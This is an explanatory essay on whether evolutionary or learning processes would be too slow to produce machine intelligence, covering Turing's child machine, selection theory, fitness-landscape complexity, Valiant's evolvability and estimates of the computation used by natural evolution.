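# Whether evolution or learning is too slow to produce machine intelligence from scratch

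## What the claim says and the terms it uses

People who want an intelligent program can write it themselves or set up a process that produces it. The process may resemble evolution, in which the computer keeps and varies the better of many candidate programs, or learning, in which one program changes through experience. A common objection to evolving or teaching a program is that it would take too long. Life on Earth began some four billion years ago and humans appeared only at the very end of that span, so a machine that started with nothing might also need an impractically long time.

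### Turing's estimate and his child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a test called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage to play it well, and he expected engineers to provide that much. He thought writing the program would be the hard part. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits). He thought a quicker method was desirable.

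Turing suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He compared the newborn brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. He assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution for two reasons. The survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure them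 faster. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, since someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Both reasons depend on a person who understands what went wrong, which natural evolution never had.

Two years earlier, in a report called *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing had considered machines that begin with almost no organisation. He described networks of simple, neuron-like units with largely random connections, which a teacher would shape by interfering with them, in a process modelled on schooling. He held that, with enough units, training could make such a network do anything a digital computer can do. The report also describes evolution as a search for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. According to Teuscher (2002), who later simulated these networks, the report was dismissed as a "schoolboy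 essay" and was not published until 1968, fourteen years after Turing's death.

### Selection, learning and networks

Evolution by selection requires that members of a population differ, that their offspring inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring each member has. Selection means keeping and copying the better variants and discarding the rest. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that improves candidate solutions by repeatedly varying them and selecting among them. It compares candidates using a measure called a fitness function.

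Learning is a change in one system's behaviour caused by its own data or experience. Unlike evolution, it doesn't require anything to die or reproduce. Many learning programs are neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 0.4. Raising the second weight to 0.1 makes the sum 1.3. The layout of units and connections is called the network's architecture, and people usually design it.

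Training means repeatedly adjusting a network's weights until the network does better at some task. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) describes the connections as becoming stronger or weaker in whichever direction maximises rewards. If the training program can calculate how the error would change with each weight, the list of those directions and rates is called the gradient.

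In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Turing described the principle for his child machine, in which whatever happened shortly before a punishment should become less likely to recur, and whatever happened before a reward more likely. He used this to teach one machine a few things, but he judged his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

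A trial is one evaluation of a candidate or one attempt at a task. The term covers both evolution and learning because Turing saw learning as a search too, for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. The number of trials can depend heavily on the search method. In one of Turing's examples, the task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 finds the answer, 81, on the 31st trial. Picking numbers at random, without keeping a record of them, takes 149 trials on average. Turing nevertheless thought random search was better for learning, where there are probably many satisfactory solutions and a systematic search may first have to cross a large region that contains none. He added that evolution has no way to record which combinations of genes have already failed.

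### The argument in four premises

According to the objection from slowness, an intelligent program may exist, but evolution or learning would take too long to find it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the speculation that an efficient program could pass Turing's test, but that finding it would take exponential resources, meaning resources that multiply with each step up in the size of the problem. A computer could then simulate a brain efficiently, but people might never be able to write the program.

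Marcus Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, stated the worry about evolution almost in its everyday form. Intelligence might be something complicated, he wrote, and evolution towards it from a short algorithm, even a cleverly designed one, "could be too slow". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Evolution needed an enormous number of trials to produce human intelligence.
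2. A machine process that starts from scratch would need a comparable number.
3. That number is out of practical reach.
4. No head start is available that would remove the need for most of those trials.

The conclusion is that neither evolution nor learning will produce machine intelligence in a practical time. Without the premise about head starts, the argument supports only the conclusion that a process starting *from scratch* would be too slow. This is a much weaker result, because engineers do not have to start from scratch. Even if any of the premises is refuted, machine intelligence could still be out of reach for some other reason.

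The premise about evolution's own trials would fall if most of them had nothing to do with intelligence, or if a far shorter history would have been enough. Biologists can at best estimate how many trials evolution used, and the number it needed may be smaller. It may also be larger, because Earth may have been exceptionally lucky. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2018) quotes Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's point that every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, however improbable that was.

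To refute the comparison between machine and nature, someone would have to show a method that gets much more out of each trial than selection does. The slowness of evolution is poor evidence for the comparison and may even count against it. In the forum post *evolution is dumb and slow right*, the writer's friends who work on technical AI safety take evolution's four billion years as a sign that selection is a bad algorithm, which an engineer would replace with something more sophisticated. If they are right, evolution's record is a weak guide to how long a better algorithm would take. The writer agrees that evolution is slow but objects that it is a physical process, whereas a computer algorithm is confined to code inside a machine.

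Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, describes evolution as a slow process that adjusts learners. Each learner starts afresh, goes through billions of learning steps while evolution takes one, and then disappears. Developers do not train AI systems that way. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between evolution and AI training, but it is not enough to estimate how many trials a machine would need.

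Whether the required number of trials is out of reach depends on hardware, money and the computation each trial takes, so an affordable machine that could run the trials would show that the number is within reach. Yampolskiy judged in 2018 that the computation needed greatly exceeded anything available or expected. His judgement depends on how much computation natural evolution used, and estimates of that differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

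The claim that there is no head start would be false if a system began with the results of earlier evolution or learning and so avoided most of the work. Hutter worried that evolution, with its enormous computational power, might have written into our genes something like Ω, a number whose first *n* binary digits hold a compact table of answers to 2^*n* problems that no general procedure can solve. The time needed to work out those digits grows faster than any computable function of *n*. Hutter suggested only that evolution could have done this, and gave no evidence that it did. He added that, since evolution has already happened, people could add the information from genes or brain structure to an AI system. He found this theoretically unsatisfying because the simple formal definition he wanted would then lack the important part of intelligence. That objection doesn't give an engineer who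 wants a working machine a reason to avoid copying the information.

### Four meanings of "slow"

A process can be slow in four ways, and the argument holds together only if its premises all use the same one.

- **Calendar time** is the number of days or years from start to finish.
- **Generations or trials** are a count, whatever the length of each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, calls evolutions slow in this sense, because a mutation with a small advantage takes hundreds of generations to spread through a large population.
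- **Data** means the examples or experience that a learner requires. A learner that gains a lot from a little has high sample efficiency.
- **Computation** is the total number of arithmetic operations. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second is a rate, and describes the speed of a computer and not the size of a job.

Evolution seems much less slow when measured in generations than in years. Yampolskiy quotes Livnat and Papadimitriou, two theorists of evolution and computation, who put the number of generations since life began 3.5 billion years ago at about 10^12 and remark that a phone's processor takes more steps than that in an hour. A computer that completed one generation every millisecond would get through all of them in about 32 years. But simulating a generation takes far more than one processor step, because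 vast numbers of organisms grew and reproduced in each one, and a faithful simulation would have to compute all of that. Whether a computer could repeat billions of years of evolution therefore depends on how much computation each generation requires.

A lack of data can limit a learner even when time and computation are plentiful. Turing pointed out that if a teacher communicates only by reward and punishment, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who has to discover the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters. If all 26 letters were equally likely at each place, the child would need log₂ 26, or about 4.7, yes-or-no answers to identify each letter, and about 127 for the line. A child who knows English would need fewer.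 A machine that receives the text needs only one copy. Turing concluded that the teacher must have other, "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which to give orders.

### A ladder of starting points

Every machine process has a starting point, which is everything in place before it begins: the architecture, learning rule, rules of the task, data and any trained weights. Four starting points recur in the debate, ranging from the one that provides the least to the one that provides the most.

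1. **Random instructions.** The computer strings commands together at random, and variation and selection do the rest. People supply the programming language and the fitness function. Interesting programs are extremely rare among such strings.
2. **Random weights in a human-designed network.** People supply the architecture, the learning rule and the task with its rewards, but no examples of how to do it well.
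3. **Random weights plus human data.** The network also receives text, pictures or recorded games that people made.
4. **Trained weights.** The process begins where an earlier training run ended, which engineers call a warm start.

Writers have used "from scratch" for all of these starting points except trained weights. For evolved software, Yampolskiy takes it to mean starting without an existing version of the program. He allows the use of ready-made library functions, so even one of the barest starting points includes a good deal of human work.

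"From scratch" can also describe a learner that starts untrained but has a designed structure. DeepMind used the title "Starting from scratch" to announce AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from random play. Pope describes each new learner in evolution as "initialized from scratch", although an animal's genes already specify its brain. In *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, Stephen Muggleton (2012) uses the Latin equivalent, "ab initio", for Turing's child machine. He describes it as a simple program that learns from rewards and punishments, and distinguishes it from a machine with built-in background knowledge. Turing left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logical inference at the outset.

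Engineers also say they are training a language model from scratch when they begin with random weights and train it on billions of words that people wrote. The initial weights contain nothing learned, but the text contains the results of a very long biological and cultural history. The most useful narrow sense of "from scratch" is therefore "without previously learned weights or evolved solutions", together with a statement of what the starting point still contains. The comparison with four billion years of evolution is most plausible when the starting point is random instructions, and becomes less plausible as the starting point includes more of what evolution and human culture have already produced.

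It is also hard to separate what a learner starts with from what it is taught. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter discusses this for AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI needs no built-in knowledge, because a teacher can present that knowledge in the first few rounds of input. Special-purpose algorithms could be supplied the same way, but Hutter writes that it would be "cheating" to then say the agent had none. The learner has not had to discover the knowledge, whether it was built into the program or taught in the first lesson.

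## How many generations selection needs

Selection can find a useful DNA sequence after trying a tiny fraction of the possible ones, because it keeps partial successes. The size of that fraction depends on whether the partial successes bring any advantage. One argument for the premise that evolution needed an enormous number of trials relies on the number of possible sequences. A stretch of DNA 1,000 letters long can take 4^1,000 forms, or about 10^602, and few of them do anything useful. That number would support the premise if evolution tested sequences blindly, without keeping partial successes.

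### Cumulative selection

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins imagined a monkey typing at random on a keyboard with 26 capital letters and a space bar, and asked how long it would take to produce the 28 characters of "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". There are 27^28 strings of that length, about 10^40. A computer that had tested ten million strings a second since the universe began, some 14 billion years ago, would have tried about 4 × 10^24 of them by now.

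Dawkins then wrote a program that started with a random string and copied it many times with occasional errors. The program picked the copy that most resembled the phrase, however slightly, and bred the next generation from that copy. In the run he printed, it reached the phrase in generation 43. He called the process cumulative selection because each generation starts from the gains of the one before.

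Dawkins himself raised the obvious objection that the program compares every copy with a stored, finished phrase, whereas evolution has no distant target and selection acts only on survival and reproduction in the present. But a search can work without a stored answer. In a later book, Dawkins described programs that evolved spider webs by scoring each web on how many flies it caught, without comparing it to an ideal web.

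A more serious problem is that Dawkins's program rewards every correct letter, whatever the other 27 are, so small improvements lead from any string to the phrase. In nature, a half-finished structure may be no more useful than none at all. Dawkins's example shows that cumulative selection is vastly faster than guessing when such a path of improvements exists, but it doesn't show how often one exists.

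### The argument that there was not enough time

In 1966 mathematicians and biologists met at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia to discuss mathematical objections to the accepted theory of evolution. The engineer Murray Eden and the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger doubted that random mutation could have produced complex organisms in the time available. Eden argued from the number of possible proteins, while Schützenberger pointed out that random changes to the text of a computer program almost always break it.

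Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, answered the general form of this argument without mentioning the symposium. They traced it to a faulty model, in which evolution searches for a word of L letters from an alphabet of K by guessing the whole word afresh each round. That search takes K^L rounds on average. They objected that a population that has acquired a better gene for the eye doesn't lose it when it acquires a better gene for the liver. Their model therefore keeps the letters that are right and guesses only the wrong ones again each round.

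The number of rounds in this second model follows from a short calculation. A letter is still wrong after r rounds with probability (1 − 1/K)^r, so on average L(1 − 1/K)^r letters are still wrong. That number falls to one when

r = ln L / ln(K / (K − 1)),

which for a large alphabet is close to K ln L. Wilf and Ewens's more exact formula for the average adds 0.577 to ln L and half a round to the result. For Dawkins's phrase, with K = 27 and L = 28, it gives about 104 rounds of one string each, against 10^40 for blind guessing.

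Wilf and Ewens chose their example to resemble a genome. They set L to 20,000, the approximate number of human genes. For K, they assumed that a population with a million births a year gets about 250 new mutations per gene per year, and that one in 10,000 of these is an improvement. The chance of an improvement is then 250/10,000, or 1 in 40, per gene per year. With K = 40, the main term of the formula gives about 390 rounds, and the fuller version gives about 414. Blind guessing would need 40^20,000 rounds, or roughly 10^32,000; the paper prints 10^34,040, apparently by mistake.

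Taken literally, the example implies that a population improves every one of its genes in about four centuries, which is far too fast. In the model, a better gene is in place as soon as it appears, whereas real ones spread slowly and many are lost by chance early on. Wilf and Ewens acknowledged that only some favourable mutations become established. Their reply refutes the inference from K^L to "not enough time", but the 390 rounds are not an estimate of how long evolution took.

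The model also assumes that a correct letter is an improvement whatever the other letters are. Genes often interact, and a mutation that helps in one genome may be useless or harmful in another, which biologists call epistasis. Suppose a string in Dawkins's example earned credit only for complete words. The longest word, METHINKS, has eight letters, so finding it would take about 27^8, or 2.8 × 10^11, guesses, compared with about a hundred rounds for the whole sentence in the original version. A computer testing ten million strings a second would still finish within a working day. If only the whole sentence earned credit, the search would need the full 10^40 guesses. The time selection needs therefore depends largely on how many changes have to be right together before any of them brings an advantage, and the length of the genome alone doesn't determine that number.

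### How much information selection can gain

Information theory gives another minimum for the number of generations. DNA has four letters, so specifying one position takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Specifying Dawkins's phrase takes 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits. His program gained them in 43 generations, at about 3 bits per generation. Picking the best of M copies can add at most log₂ M bits, so with a hundred copies per generation the limit would be 6.6 bits per generation.

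Natural selection works through differences in the number of offspring, and those differences have a limit, because no organism can reproduce without bound. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, treat the variation in fitness as a cost and define it as

C = Σ x w log₂ w,

where x is the share of the population that has a given set of genes, w is the fitness of that set relative to the population's average, and the sum runs over all the sets present. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average number, C = ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961) was among the first to treat selection as a process that accumulates information. As Hledík and colleagues describe it, the early work held that the gain per generation could not exceed the cost. A population that lost half its members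 to selection each time would then gain at most one bit per generation.

Sexual reproduction can raise that rate a great deal. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits David MacKay with showing that selection gains information faster when recombination mixes two parents' genes than when offspring have a single parent. Suppose a genome has 10,000 positions, and each individual starts with a good or bad version at each position with equal probability. The number of good versions then varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2 = 50. The better half of the population averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if only that half breeds, the next generation has about 40 more good versions per individual.

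Recombination then shuffles the survivors' genes and restores most of the variation, so the next round of selection can make similar progress. If the population is large enough to avoid losing good versions by chance, continuing the calculation gives about 200 generations to fill all 10,000 positions with them, an average of about 50 bits per generation. A genome a hundred times larger would take only ten times as long, because the gain per generation grows with the square root of genome size. In a population of clones, the same selection soon leaves only copies of the best original genome, and further progress has to wait for new mutations.

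Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. The information gained in one generation is at most k × N × C, where N is the population size, C is the cost of selection, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. This limit is about N times the early one. Populations come close to it only when selection on each individual gene is weak. When selection is strong, much of the cost goes toward making a variant spread quickly, which adds no information to the final genome. In the most extreme case, only carriers of one variant reproduce, so the variant takes over in a single generation and the population gains only one bit per unit of cost.

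Their worked figures are for the human genome, whose 3 × 10^9 base pairs could hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits. With an effective population of 10,000 (the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same influence), k = 2 and a cost of 0.03 bits, the limit is

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation.

A million generations, or 25 million years at 25 years a generation, could thus accumulate 6 × 10^8 bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity. The early limit would have allowed 30,000 bits in the same time. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that evolution ever gained so much so fast, since some of the selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier adaptations. The population also needs selection to keep what it has gained, because mutation steadily erodes it, but the amount needed can be small. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals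 with 1,000 genes under weak selection maintained 88 bits using 0.0012 bits of selection per generation.

Dividing the limit by the population size, N, gives k × C bits per individual, which does not depend on N. In the human example this is 0.06 bits per individual, so the 6 × 10^8 bits would take 10^10 individuals. A larger population therefore reduces the number of generations needed but not the number of individuals. An evolutionary algorithm uses computation to evaluate each individual, or candidate, so the number of individuals matters more to someone running one than the number of generations.

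To calculate from this the minimum number of generations needed to evolve human intelligence, we would have to know how many bits of the genome are needed to build an intelligent brain. The genome's total capacity is an upper limit on that number, and it is far too small to list each of the brain's connections. A maximum rate of information gain also does not show whether selection can make progress at all.

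### When the search takes exponential time

Computer scientists classify searches by how their running time grows with the size of the problem, L. Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of L, such as L² or L³, while exponential time, such as 2^L, multiplies by a fixed factor each time L increases by one. At L = 100, L³ is a million and 2^L is about 10^30. An exponential-time search is hopeless for long sequences, however fast each step is.

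In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked how long a population takes to evolve a new function. In their basic model, the target region contains every DNA sequence that differs from one ideal sequence in no more than a certain fraction of positions. All sequences outside the region are equally fit, so selection gives no guidance and the population drifts at random until it reaches the region.

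Random drift tends to lead away from the target. Suppose half of a sequence's positions are correct. A mutation hits a correct position half the time and always makes it wrong. The other half of the time it hits a wrong position, but only one of the three possible replacement letters is correct, so the chance of an improvement is 1/6, a third of the chance of a step away. The two chances are equal only when a quarter of the positions are correct, which is the average for a random sequence. Chatterjee and colleagues accordingly found a sharp threshold. The search takes polynomial time if the target region extends to sequences that are wrong in more than three-quarters of positions, and exponential time if it stops short of that.

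Even a target that includes every sequence at least half right can be out of reach. For sequences of 1,000 letters, the binomial distribution implies that about one in 10^64 falls within such a target. Bacteria that divide every 20 to 30 minutes would have completed fewer than 10^14 generations in 3.5 billion years. Using many populations does not close such a gap, because a number of independent searches polynomial in the sequence length, started far from the target, still almost certainly fails in polynomial time. Recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length. Having many targets scattered through the space does not necessarily help either.

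Chatterjee and colleagues proposed a solution they call regeneration. Gene duplication, in which an organism acquires a spare copy of a working gene, may repeatedly produce starting sequences only a few mutations from a new function. If a copy has 1,000 letters and is two mutations away, the first mutation is right with probability 2/3,000 and the second with probability 1/3,000, so about one copy in 4.5 million goes straight to the target. Most of the others mutate away from the target and may never reach it. But if duplication keeps supplying new copies, one of them soon succeeds, even without selection along the way. The number of attempts needed is polynomial in the sequence length L, because the number of missing mutations stays fixed as L grows.

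A fast search needs both a start close to the target and a steady supply of such starts. With a single close start, the expected search is still exponentially long because the population can drift away, and repeated starts from far away are no faster. Evolution can therefore reach a new function quickly if it already has something similar and can return to it repeatedly. This matters for the premise about head starts, because natural evolution itself reused earlier results for most of its history.

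Wilf and Ewens assume that every correct letter brings an advantage, while Chatterjee and colleagues, in their basic model, assume that none does until a sequence reaches the target region. Neither assumption can hold for all of evolution. Chatterjee and colleagues extend their result to some landscapes that slope outside the target, and they argue that a flat landscape reasonably approximates a rugged one, where low peaks trap a population. They also mention functions common enough among random sequences to be found without a long search. Bartel and Szostak, for example, isolated a new ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, from a pool of random sequences. Chatterjee and colleagues doubt that long sequences could be found this way.

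### Slow climbs on rugged landscapes

Biologists picture genomes as points on a landscape, where neighbours differ by one mutation and height represents fitness. A local peak is a genome that no single mutation improves. Biologists traditionally worried that selection would get stuck on a nearby peak, below much higher ones. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, pointed out that on some landscapes, which he calls hard, a population cannot reach even a local peak in a reasonable number of steps. The University of Oxford's summary of his work, *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, compares such a landscape to a maze rather than a mountain.

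A population can take a very large number of steps to reach a fitness peak even if every step raises its fitness. For example, three genes that can each be 0 or 1 have eight possible genomes. If fitness rises by one at each step of the sequence 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100, a population can climb through all eight, because each genome differs from the next by a single mutation. With 30 genes arranged in the same way, the climb takes 2^30 − 1 steps, which is more than a billion. This example has a shortcut, because one mutation in the first gene leads from 000 directly to the peak at 100. On the hardest fitness landscapes, every uphill route from some starting points is exponentially long in the number of genes.

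Fairly simple interactions between genes are enough to produce such landscapes. The interactions can be drawn as a network, with a line between any two genes that affect each other's contribution to fitness. *Local search for valued constraint satisfaction parameterized by treedepth* (Kaznatcheev, 2024) recounts that if each gene has two versions and the network is a tree, with no closed loops, then no climb is long. Slightly more complex networks allow exponentially long climbs. These first become possible at pathwidth 2, where pathwidth measures roughly how far a network departs from a simple chain. By pathwidth 4, even a population that always takes the steepest step can need exponentially many steps. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) constructs networks of pathwidth 3 in which every route up is exponentially long.

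There is also evidence that no search method would do better on all such landscapes. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) concludes that no evolutionary process can efficiently reach a local peak on every landscape in the NK model, even when K is only 2. In this standard model, the contribution of each of N genes depends on its own state and on K other genes. The proof assumes that some problems of finding a local optimum have no polynomial-time solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The same assumption rules out every other polynomial-time algorithm, so an engineer could not avoid the problem simply by replacing selection.

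These are worst cases, and they do not show that biological landscapes are hard. Kaznatcheev offers candidates for hard landscapes in biology, ranging from single genes to complex organisms with costly learning, but says it is an open empirical question how common they are. Theorists are now looking for families of landscapes that guarantee short climbs, and are also trying to build ever simpler landscapes with long ones, according to *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026).

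Hard fitness landscapes would not necessarily have delayed intelligence either. A population that never reaches a peak can keep improving indefinitely, which Kaznatcheev presents as an explanation for open-ended evolution. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) gives Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli* bacteria as an example of this. Human intelligence had to help its owners survive and reproduce, but it did not have to be a local fitness peak.

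### Valiant's theory of evolvability

Results about landscapes leave open the prior question of what sort of ability produces a landscape that selection can climb. In *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Valiant (2009) tried to answer it by treating evolution as a restricted form of learning.

He supposes that an organism meets situations described by n variables, each either +1 or −1. One variable might indicate whether a cell is producing a certain protein. An ideal function f gives the best response to each situation, also +1 or −1, and the organism's genes encode some other function r. The performance of r is the average of f(x) × r(x) over the situations x that the organism meets. It is 1 if r always agrees with f, 0 if they agree half the time and −1 if they never agree.

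In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of r, and selection compares them by their performance on a limited number of experiences. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class from any starting point, with the number of generations, variants and experiences all growing polynomially. Selection depends only on each variant's overall score, not on which situations went wrong or why.

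Valiant proved that conjunctions, a simple class of functions that respond with +1 only when certain variables are all +1, are evolvable when all situations are equally common. Suppose the ideal function requires x₁ and x₄ to be +1. An organism that always responds with +1 is right in a quarter of situations and has a performance of −0.5. One that checks only x₁ is right in three-quarters and scores 0.5, and one that checks both scores 1. Each of these steps takes a single mutation that adds, removes or swaps one variable, and there are only about n² such mutations to try at each stage.

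Parity functions are different. An odd parity function responds with +1 when an odd number of the variables in a set S are +1. If the organism's function uses any set other than S, it agrees with the ideal function in exactly half of all situations, so its performance is 0. An organism that has 49 of 50 variables right does no better than one that has none right. With 100 variables there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets, and performance doesn't reveal which of the wrong ones are closer to S. Valiant showed that either the number of generations or the size of the population must then grow exponentially with the number of variables.

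Other methods can learn parities easily. A learner that sees individual situations and the correct responses can treat them as simultaneous equations and solve for S. With 100 variables, slightly more than 100 examples usually suffice. Selection is exponentially slower on this task than a method that uses the details of each example, so a machine would not necessarily need as many trials as evolution did. Only learners that use those details in the right way have this advantage.

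Vitaly Feldman showed that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner can acquire by correlational statistical queries, as Kanade (2011) summarises in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*. Such a learner can propose a function and receive an estimate of how well it correlates with the right answers, but it never sees an individual answer. It is easy to show that every evolvable class can be learned this way, because selection uses only scores of this kind. For the converse, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes how to construct an evolutionary algorithm that imitates the learner's queries. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that the equivalence still holds when the ideal function gradually changes.

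According to Kanade, Feldman also showed that no evolutionary process of this kind can guarantee even slightly better than chance performance for all linear separators if it has to cope with every possible distribution of situations. A linear separator is much like a single unit in a neural network, whose response depends on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Evolution can do much better under particular distributions, as it does for conjunctions when all situations are equally common.

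None of these theorems gives the number of generations needed to evolve a brain. Nobody has written down what they would need as inputs, which are the ideal function for an intelligent animal and the distribution of situations it meets. The negative results also apply to classes of functions as a whole, and a hard class can have easy members. Selection may fail on most parity functions and still find one that depends on a single variable, and the abilities our ancestors needed may also have been easy members of a hard class. Genes also build a brain that goes on to learn, so selection did not have to find an adult's responses directly.

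Valiant suggested that evolution reached complex organisms through a series of stages rather than by selection for one goal from the beginning. In his account, each stage had a target that was evolvable at the time because of the environment and what earlier stages had produced, a combination he called "serendipitous". For intelligence, nobody knows what the stages were, how many generations each took, or whether a different history could have skipped some of them.

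## How much computation natural evolution used

Repeating evolution on a computer would require simulating the animals in each generation. Nearly all animals have neurons, or nerve cells, which work throughout the animal's life. Researchers have estimated the computation needed to simulate these neurons by multiplying three numbers: the time since the first nervous systems, the number of neurons alive at any moment, and the operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second. Their figures imply totals from about 10^41 floating-point operations (FLOP) to more than 10^51.

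### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom made this estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) while examining an argument for optimism about AI. The argument is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers could produce it too by running evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers. Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast those computers would have to be.

The estimate counts evolution only from the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. Much of the selection in Earth's history may have gone into the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, which engineers don't need to re-evolve because computers run on electricity. The later start also leaves far fewer organisms to simulate. About 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) are alive today, compared with 10^19 insects.

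A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons. If every insect had that many, there would be 10^24 insect neurons in the world. This is probably too high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand each. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied it by ten to cover all other animals and got 10^25. Humans added almost nothing to the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

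The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than real time. For 10^25 neurons, the required rate is 10^25 × 10^9 × the operations per second needed to simulate one neuron in real time. Multiplying that rate by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total number of operations.

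| Model of the neuron | FLOP per second per neuron | Rate for a one-year run (FLOP per second) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley (realistic electrical behaviour) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental (each neuron divided into parts) | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

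Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper end agrees with their factors, but the lower end doesn't. Their least demanding neuron models need two to three orders of magnitude less computation than the very simple neuron, or at least 1 FLOP per second. Multiplying that by their other factors, 10^25 and 10^9, gives 10^34 FLOP per second. A rate of 10^31 would require a neuron model that uses a thousandth of an operation per second, and they list no model that uses so little. The corrected range is 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP in total.

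The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that pace, supercomputers would need a century to gain the 15 orders of magnitude required to reach the printed lower end, and about 120 years to gain the 18 required to reach the corrected one.

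### Cotra's estimate and a single human lifetime

The estimate later writers discuss most comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody could measure that, so she compared it with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. One was the computation that all animal brains performed during evolution.

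Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was tiny and had about as much computing power as a nematode, a small worm. One well-studied nematode species has about 7,500 synapses, or connections between neurons, and she credited each worm with 10^4 FLOP per second. Some 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time, so together they perform about 10^25 FLOP per second. Animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds. The product is

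10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra's estimate is close to the lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Their total comes mostly from insects and hers from worms, and theirs is as low as 3 × 10^41 only if simulating a neuron takes one operation per second. With their very simple model of a single neuron, their total is about 3,000 times larger than Cotra's. The choice of neuron model accounts for ten orders of magnitude in their range, far more than any plausible error in the number of insects.

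Cotra estimated that one human lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude less than the 10^41 FLOP estimated for evolution. She took the brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second and allowed 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, for a person to grow from a baby to peak productivity. This covers only the computation of one brain whose plan evolution had already found, while the estimate for evolution also covers the search for that plan, including the lives of all the animals in which selection tested it.

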